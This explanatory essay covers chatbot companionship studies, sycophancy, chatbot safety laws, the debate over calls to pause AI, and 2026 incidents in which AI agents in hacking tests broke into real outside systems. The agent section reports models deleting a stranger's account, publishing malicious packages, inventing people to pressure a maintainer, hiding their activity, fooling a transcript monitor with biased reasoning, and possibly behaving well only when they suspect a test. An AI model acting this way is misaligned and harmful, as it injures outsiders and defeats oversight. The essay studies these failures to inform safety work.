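General-purpose chatbots look less helpful. In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran month-long randomised trials with 3,532 people and varied how relationship-seeking the model's behaviour was. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less as the month went on but grew more attached to them. A month of heavy use did not measurably improve mental or social health. In a four-week trial with 981 adults by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

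In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, Ryan McBain and colleagues found that 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those thought it had helped. Sycophancy makes such ratings hard to interpret. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile, but they rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

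None of these trials enrolled children, and all were far too small to detect a rare, severe harm. If no case of some harm occurs among n participants, a trial can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/n. For 3,532 people that is roughly one in 1,200, which would mean almost 700,000 cases among 800 million users. The trials therefore support neither the claim that chatbots are safe for teenagers nor the claim that chatbots commonly drive them to suicide. Evidence on the worst outcomes will have to come from case records, including the sealed logs.

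### Remedies and their supporters

Capability-focused writers and the companies put more weight on training and evaluation. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before a release. It worked with more than 170 clinicians on how ChatGPT responds to distress, and reported in October 2025 that a new model gave the desired response in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in summer 2025, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in all but one of the models.

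This work reaches every user at once, including adults, and depends on the company continuing to want it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who missed its warmth protested, and the company restored it for subscribers within days. OpenAI did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

Sociotechnical campaigners favour liability, age limits and rules about design. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a public procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for users they know to be minors. They must also remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The reminder looks weak because Character.AI's active users average two hours a day,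 by the company's own figures, so many would never see it.

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243 because he feared the stricter bill could amount to a ban for minors. Attorney General Rob Bonta had supported the vetoed bill. Kelley Drye (2025) quotes the bill's declaration that giving children companion chatbots without adequate protection is "a reckless social experiment". A ban would be the surest way to protect children, but it would also take away the homework help that Habib used for years without trouble, and age checks might require everyone to show identification. A ban for minors would not protect adults, who account for three of the five deaths in the first eight coordinated cases.

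Some support has come from across the usual divisions. OpenAI praised SB 243, and in January 2026 it agreed with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, to back a joint ballot measure in California in place of their rival ones. The Center for Humane Technology, which became well known in AI policy through a 2023 talk that opened with the risk of human extinction, assisted Garcia's lawyers and welcomed the ruling in her favour. The two sides agree more about what went wrong than about what to do about it. Soares, for example, shares the families' alarm, but he wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence, which would leave today's companion apps on the market.

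In a December 2025 letter to 13 companies, 42 attorneys general drew on both approaches. They asked for safety testing, the developers' remedy, and for warnings and recall procedures like those for a faulty car, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Further chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Character.AI expects to hand over its platform around 31 December 2026.

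## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Chatbots harm people mainly through what they say, but AI agents can also do harm by acting. Between July and October 2026, four AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that agents had attacked real computer systems or people during tests of the agents' hacking skills.

The tests at Anthropic and the British institute were "capture the flag" exercises. The tester hides a piece of information, the flag, on a practice network, and the agent has to break in and find it. The agent does wrong only if it attacks something outside the exercise.

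### What the agents did, and who noticed

On 21 July, OpenAI became the first to disclose a break-in, reporting that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

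Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, the practice machines were connected. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, got into a database with several hundred rows and deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages for danger. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's database. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

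On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

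Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered another company's systems during a misconfigured test involving an outside firm. In September, NBC News reported that Google had admitted that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot has also disclosed rogue behaviour by agents.

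Most of what the public knows comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July had noticed anything. In its first search, Anthropic missed a set of transcripts, including the one from January that contained the fourth break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders can sometimes find traces too. In September the evaluator Transluce published a report on rogue agent activity it had found on a public website.

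### Evidence that the models were at fault

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). In September it withdrew that judgement and identified two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured whatever let them continue. The revision is more credible because a company has little to gain from finding fault with its own models.

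The revision is based on experiments with the transcripts. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during its attack, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1 percent as signs of the real internet, so it could recognise the evidence but mostly failed to do so while pursuing the flag.

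The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that its surroundings were real. In 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, the model acknowledged that they might be real, but it still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, as often as before. A blunt statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the attack in 90 percent of replays if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier.

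Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran similar replays for the UK institute, using simulated responses so that nothing reached the internet. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 statements. When asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

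The model's arguments were also poor in a consistent way. A piece of evidence E should change the odds that a person is fake only as far as it is likelier with a fake person than with a real one:

odds after = odds before × P(E | fake) / P(E | real)

The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited this file as a sign of a staged target in 90 percent of its answers. Many real programmers use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to appear in a real project as in a staged one and should barely change the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid arguments of this sort, all for the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was fake. A model that wrongly doubled the odds for each argument would go from even odds to 32,768 to 1 without any real evidence. One was the circular argument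 that the maintainer could not be a stranger because no responsible designer would let an agent attack a stranger.

These findings depend heavily on what the models wrote about themselves and on grades from other AI models. The replays also began partway through an attack, when Mythos 5 already had a plan to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped to finish tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which did have access, found no definite cause.

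Comparing models in the same situation gives clearer evidence. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed one point in the British transcript with four models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for the other three. This gap suggests that the choice of model mattered, not just the test set-up.

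### Evidence that the arrangement was at fault

Anthropic partly blames the test set-up. TechSpot quotes it as describing a "failure of operational security" along with models that are not "perfectly aligned". All four of its incidents happened in tests run by one contractor, and Anthropic believes none would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended. The instructions wrongly told the models they were offline and did not list which systems they could attack. Filters on the public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but testers switch such filters off to measure a model's full ability.

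The Opus 4.6 case shows most clearly how the set-up contributed. The model accidentally cut off its own practice target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to the flag and broke into the stranger's machine. A working exit would probably have prevented that break-in, though an agent that can't quit also has the option of doing nothing.

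The UK institute connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look unsolvable by permitted means. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents as they worked. The institute had accepted these risks with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had some warning, because one week before it detected the attack, it published a finding of cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

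Commercial pressure is the least documented part of this explanation. AI companies test models shortly before releasing them and compete to release them first, which plausibly leaves less time to check a contractor's network. But the UK institute made comparable mistakes even though it sells nothing. Competition between companies may still have contributed to those mistakes by setting the pace at which new models arrived.

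Engineers have a general theory of such failures, called system safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that safety is a property of a whole system and that accidents happen when nothing enforces the necessary limits on its parts. A system can fail even when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that examining the software alone cannot ensure safety.

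Leveson argues that anyone or anything controlling a process needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the process and feedback from it. Anthropic's staff wanted an isolated test and could have cut the connection, but they wrongly believed the test was isolated, and nobody was reading the logs that would have corrected them. The institute's staff knew about the open connection, but their idea of what agents would do with it was out of date. Leveson also warned that organisations tend to drift towards greater risk while nothing goes wrong, which fits the institute's own account.

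In system safety, an AI agent is also a controller. Mythos 5 received hours of feedback that its picture of the world was wrong, and it explained the feedback away. System safety therefore gives no reason to excuse the model, and treats its behaviour as one of several things that somebody should have constrained.

### Whether safety is a model property

Narayanan and Kapoor took the sociotechnical position further in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email, for example, cannot determine whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. They concluded that developers are unlikely to achieve safety by changing models alone and that most defences should be outside the model.

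The break-ins support the essay's point about context. The same act was correct on the practice network and harmful outside it, so a list of forbidden acts could not have distinguished the two cases. Isolating the practice network would also have protected outsiders, regardless of how any model behaved.

However, the essay's reason for looking beyond the model applies less well to agents. A model that writes one email has only a single request as context. The agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours and gathered more evidence about their surroundings than any of their supervisors had. Mythos 5 failed because of what it did with that context, and other models did much better with the same context, so the difference is hard to attribute to anything but the models.

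Defences outside the model can also depend on the model. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions when researchers removed the model's reasoning, but about 1 percent when it could read the reasoning, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that the world was fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attacks outsiders in 10 percent of runs and a monitor misses 10 percent of attacks. If the two failures are independent, 1 percent of runs contain an undetected attack, but if the reasoning behind each attack also deceives the monitor, the share stays close to 10 percent.

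Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that their essay was mainly about misuse, in which a person hides the context from the model. In 2023 they and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that alignment does protect against accidental harm, and nobody intended these break-ins. The evidence therefore weakens the claim in the essay's title, and the common reading of it, more than their position as a whole. The evidence is mixed on their later view that monitoring and ordinary security can control AI without a solution to alignment. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably, but the monitor that read transcripts afterwards failed in the most serious of the company's cases.

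### A forecast with victims

People alarmed about AI usually argue that capable agents will gather resources whatever their goal, but until 2026 they relied largely on thought experiments and small laboratory cases. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an email account. It thought the account required a phone number, and it needed money to get one, so it looked for money. This is the predicted pattern on a small scale, and the goal was only a test flag.

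When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the British case, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute wrote that goal-directed deception of this kind was "largely theoretical" until recently. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* notes that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, tells it to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

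These cases have victims, dates, logs and a named contractor, which is the kind of evidence sociotechnical researchers work with. The known damage is tiny compared with the Dutch benefits scandal, but a firm whose database was broken into has suffered a present harm, and its lawyers can ask who is liable without taking a view on superintelligence. The Record reports that the disclosures rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment. Safety researchers who had discussed agents that disregard limits as a future problem could now study transcripts of real cases.

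The incidents provide much less support for forecasts of a takeover. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. McKerchar, a security executive at Sophos, called OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Better containment could have prevented the damage, though containment is harder when a model finds an unknown flaw in its own container.

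### Newer models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to measure how common such attacks are. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran its own simulation and counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity, so its figures are higher.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK institute) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
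|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in both simulations, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. GPT-5.5's result of zero is not very reassuring, because when GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the reasons they gave were mostly practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same reasoning might have attacked. The newer Claude models mostly gave the reason that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

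XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why the newer Claude models improved. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to better training and found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning. The UK institute replies that these models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and so may have behaved well only for the test.

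A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model suspects an alignment test, and suppose that it never attacks in those runs. If it attacks at rate *u* when it suspects nothing, testers will observe the rate

r = (1 − a)u

Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 runs, so by the 3/n rule its attack rate is unlikely to exceed about 1 percent. But suppose, for illustration, that it suspected a test in 90 percent of those runs. Only the other 30 would then be evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and its attack rate in that situation could be as high as 10 percent. Testers can't measure suspicion just by counting how often a model writes it down. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2 percent of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of cases.

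Suspecting that its surroundings are fake can skew a model's results the other way, because the model may attack targets that it would leave alone if it thought they were real. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its rate of 32 percent may therefore exaggerate what it would do outside a simulation. This could help explain why OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, while the institute found it over four times as likely to attempt an attack.

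Testers can't dismiss such attacks, though, because models also make this mistake when their surroundings are real, as Mythos 5 did in July. OpenAI found that models said they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, which was real work. At that rate, a million tasks would include about 7,600 in which an agent might think its actions have no consequences. Records of ordinary use could show how agents behave when they have less reason to suspect a test, but companies hold nearly all of those records. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls for test environments that prevent harm however the models behave.

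## Calls for a pause and the charge of distraction

After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, more people demanded that companies slow down or stop building the most powerful AI. Critics answered with the distraction argument, an objection from 2023 that focusing on extinction or superintelligence draws attention and resources away from present harm. For years people mostly asserted or denied this, but researchers have now tested parts of it.

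### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause. The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. More than 31,000 people have signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

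"Stochastic Parrots" was the first work the letter cited as evidence of "profound risks". Gebru and her co-authors replied within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after leaving Google (DAIR, 2023). They welcomed the letter's proposal for watermarks but called much of the rest fearmongering about imaginary "powerful digital minds". The real harms, they wrote, were the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products produce. They also objected that a footnote in the letter listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, even though eugenics has had real victims.

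Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms was partly unfair. The signatories had asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and had called for liability, but they had written nothing about the workers or the data. Margaret Mitchell, another author of the paper, objected to the letter's priorities. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

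No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, because they were in a "race to the bottom".

In May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose theory of accumulating harms links present damage to catastrophe. The statement proposed no policy. Its organisers explained that people were discussing many urgent risks from AI but found it hard to raise the most severe ones. Like those focused on present harms, the organisers thought their own subject was being neglected.

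*Big bang, low bar* replies to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that took the critics' side and told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, made the argument on moral grounds in an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that AI already threatens the lives of poor and marginalised people, and that waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that their lives don't matter until then. No experiment could refute this, because it is a claim about who deserves concern. But it applies only to people who would wait, and someone can fear extinction and still want to help the people AI harms now.

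### From a six-month pause to a proposed ban

The demands have since become more drastic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also signed. More than 134,000 people have signed.

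At a symposium in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders discussed AI's harms, listing job losses, lonely young people confiding in chatbots, surveillance and false information, then named loss of human control as the gravest danger, according to Common Dreams. In early September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan for a bill. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Phillips (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek treaties.

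Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic around the same time. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Resigning is good evidence that someone means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

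Dario Amodei had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, and in autumn 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which applies only to Anthropic and does not stop its smaller experiments. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

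| Date | Who | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| October 2025 | Signatories of the superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | Permanently |
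| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI research | Until a US safety regime exists |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks |

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

To test the distraction argument, one has to say what is supposed to move. It could be public concern, researchers' effort, money or lawmaking. In each case, let X be the attention that extinction gets and P the attention that present harm gets, and define

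σ = (change in P) / (change in X)

If σ is −1, all the extra attention to extinction comes from attention to present harm. If σ is 0, the two are independent, and if it is positive, worry about one increases worry about the other. The distraction argument holds only if σ is negative. σ may well differ from case to case, because a newspaper's front page has limited space, while a reader who hears of a new danger can worry more overall.

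In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, all participants then rated how capable AI was of causing outcomes such as biased decisions or a threat to humanity, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

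Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point increase could be due to chance. The first experiment's figures give a σ of 0.18/0.28, or about +0.6, whereas distraction would make σ negative. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

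One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. They therefore applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly missed (the adjusted p-value was 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). When they repeated the measurement in the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was well within chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, so any real effect of this kind is probably small.

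This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but that goes too far. The participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, while the public has seen such headlines for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas an editor has to choose which ones to cover. The control group read nothing, but a newspaper without a story about extinction might have run one about a biased hiring tool instead. Hoes and Gilardi's result concerns what readers feel, and DAIR's authors were at least as worried about what journalists cover and politicians act on.

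Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who want to prevent extinction have a practical reason to campaign about present harms.

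### Two fields that seldom work together

Two recent studies of published research are relevant to the claim about researchers' effort. Both divide the literature into "AI safety" and "AI ethics". This division is cruder than the one between capability-focused and sociotechnical work, but overlaps with it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They then grouped authors by the keywords in their papers and linked people who had written together. They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined people in the same group. If authors who worked in only one field had paired up at random, the share would have been about half.

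The gap is real, but the method exaggerates it. Two people whose only papers are two safety papers they wrote together will both be labeled "safety", so their link automatically counts as in-group. In addition, 51 percent of authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their work, a large share for two communities said to be separate.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the connections between the fields run through very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration is typical of scientific networks. A path of five steps or fewer connects 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety authors. For pairs of ethics authors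 the figure is only 15 percent, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, including work by 35 laboratories and individuals. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it dealt with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers with low scores on both counted as "disengaged".

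| Mode | Papers | What the paper does |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% | Hardly deals with the other field |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 | Sets the two fields' concerns side by side without debating them |
| Critical bridging | 59 | Debates the differences and builds something joint |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | Rejects the other field's view of the problem |

Open hostility is rare in the research literature, however common it is on social media. About one ethics paper in 70 confronts safety research, and about one safety paper in 300 confronts ethics. The large share of papers that do not engage with the other field is not very surprising, since a paper on making an image classifier robust has no particular reason to discuss police surveillance. The model's scores were fairly uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the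 model was only 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

Of the 163 papers that engage with the other field, about three quarters in each field question what evaluations of AI can establish, which is the problem of construct validity. The fields also overlap on values, as when a paper uses a safety technique to ask whose morals a model should follow. They hardly overlap on technical work. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness to attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

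Neither study shows that safety research draws attention or resources away from ethics research. Two fields can both grow with no contact between them, and Roytburg and Miller counted almost equal numbers of papers, 2,874 on safety alone and 2,959 on ethics alone. Testing for distraction would require data on how many researchers moved from one field to the other after 2023, or on how universities divided new posts between them. Separation may be harmful for a different reason, because researchers in the two fields can solve the same problem twice.

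### Money and law remain untested

The claim that research on extinction takes money from work on present harms may be the most plausible one, because budgets are finite, but it is also the hardest to check. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, although they suspect it may be a main cause of the hostility. A donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, in which case no money was diverted from audits of hiring software. A proper test would follow the same foundations from before 2023 and compare those that began funding research on extinction with similar ones that did not. If only the first group cut its grants for work on discrimination, the claim would have real support.

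At least one group has spent money in the other direction. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states where, it says, people already feel AI's economic effects.

The evidence on lawmaking is limited to examples, which point in several directions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of very large models to report their safety tests and told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. The European Union's AI Act likewise restricts uses such as social scoring and adds duties for the most capable models. In both cases, policymakers who had heard a great deal about extinction still addressed present harms. President Trump revoked both parts of Biden's order in January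 2025. For people in either camp who wanted AI regulated, opponents of regulation were a bigger obstacle than the other camp.

Britain provides the best example for the distraction argument. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias. Phillips cites the institute's turn from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks as a sign that officials take these dangers seriously. The turn also meant that a public body with limited staff stopped focusing on a present harm. Yet the new priorities included fraud and images of child abuse, which are present harms too, so it isn't clear that fear of extinction was the reason the institute dropped bias.

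### The argument in 2026

Gebru now focuses more on liability than on attention. In an October interview with Democracy Now!, she argued that behind the marketing, executives such as Musk, Altman and Amodei are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that govern it.

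Her explanation fits companies that issue warnings and then write their own safety policies, but it fits the campaigners much less well. The signatories of the pause letter asked for liability, and in 2024 the Center for AI Safety's political arm backed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, and the governor vetoed it. If talk of extinction were simply a way for companies to escape liability, they should have welcomed the bill. Gebru could correctly answer that the bill covered only catastrophes and would have done nothing for a worker rejected by a hiring tool.

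In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) extended to Sanders's symposium their charge that AI's promoters and doomsayers both think AI is inevitable. In September Bender and colleagues added that policymakers who talk of an AI apocalypse are falling for "the narrative of Big Tech". The charge of inevitability fits an executive who says that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be his company, but it does not fit people who propose a ban, because they must think superintelligence can be prevented. In 2023 DAIR's authors rejected the idea of a "preordained path" on which people can choose only how fast to run, and Sanders and Casar could use the same words to defend their bill. The two sides still disagree about whether the technology is powerful, and the mathematical results of 2026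 count against Bender and Hanna's position.

Phillips argues from the left that the hype and the danger are both real. He accepts that companies exaggerate and that earlier alarms, from overpopulation to nanotechnology, came to nothing. But he writes that the moral of the boy who cried wolf is not that wolves don't exist. He notes that many people who want stronger precautions have nothing to sell, including independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to banks. He adds that one can find extinction implausible and still expect much greater dangers than the critics do. This is a good answer to the charge of marketing, because a claim can be both useful to a company and true. It doesn't answer the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, whom Phillips quotes asking by what mechanism AI would kill literally everyone, because a bank failure caused by AI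 would be a disaster but wouldn't explain how extinction would happen.

DAIR's authors blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to future generations, for the interest in hypothetical risks, but the case for concern doesn't depend on it. If there were a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive would be 82 million. Someone who cared only about people alive today would still have reason to act. The calculation depends on the 1 percent, though, and no method exists for measuring it. Hubinger's estimate is ten times higher, and Bender and Hanna would presumably put it near zero.

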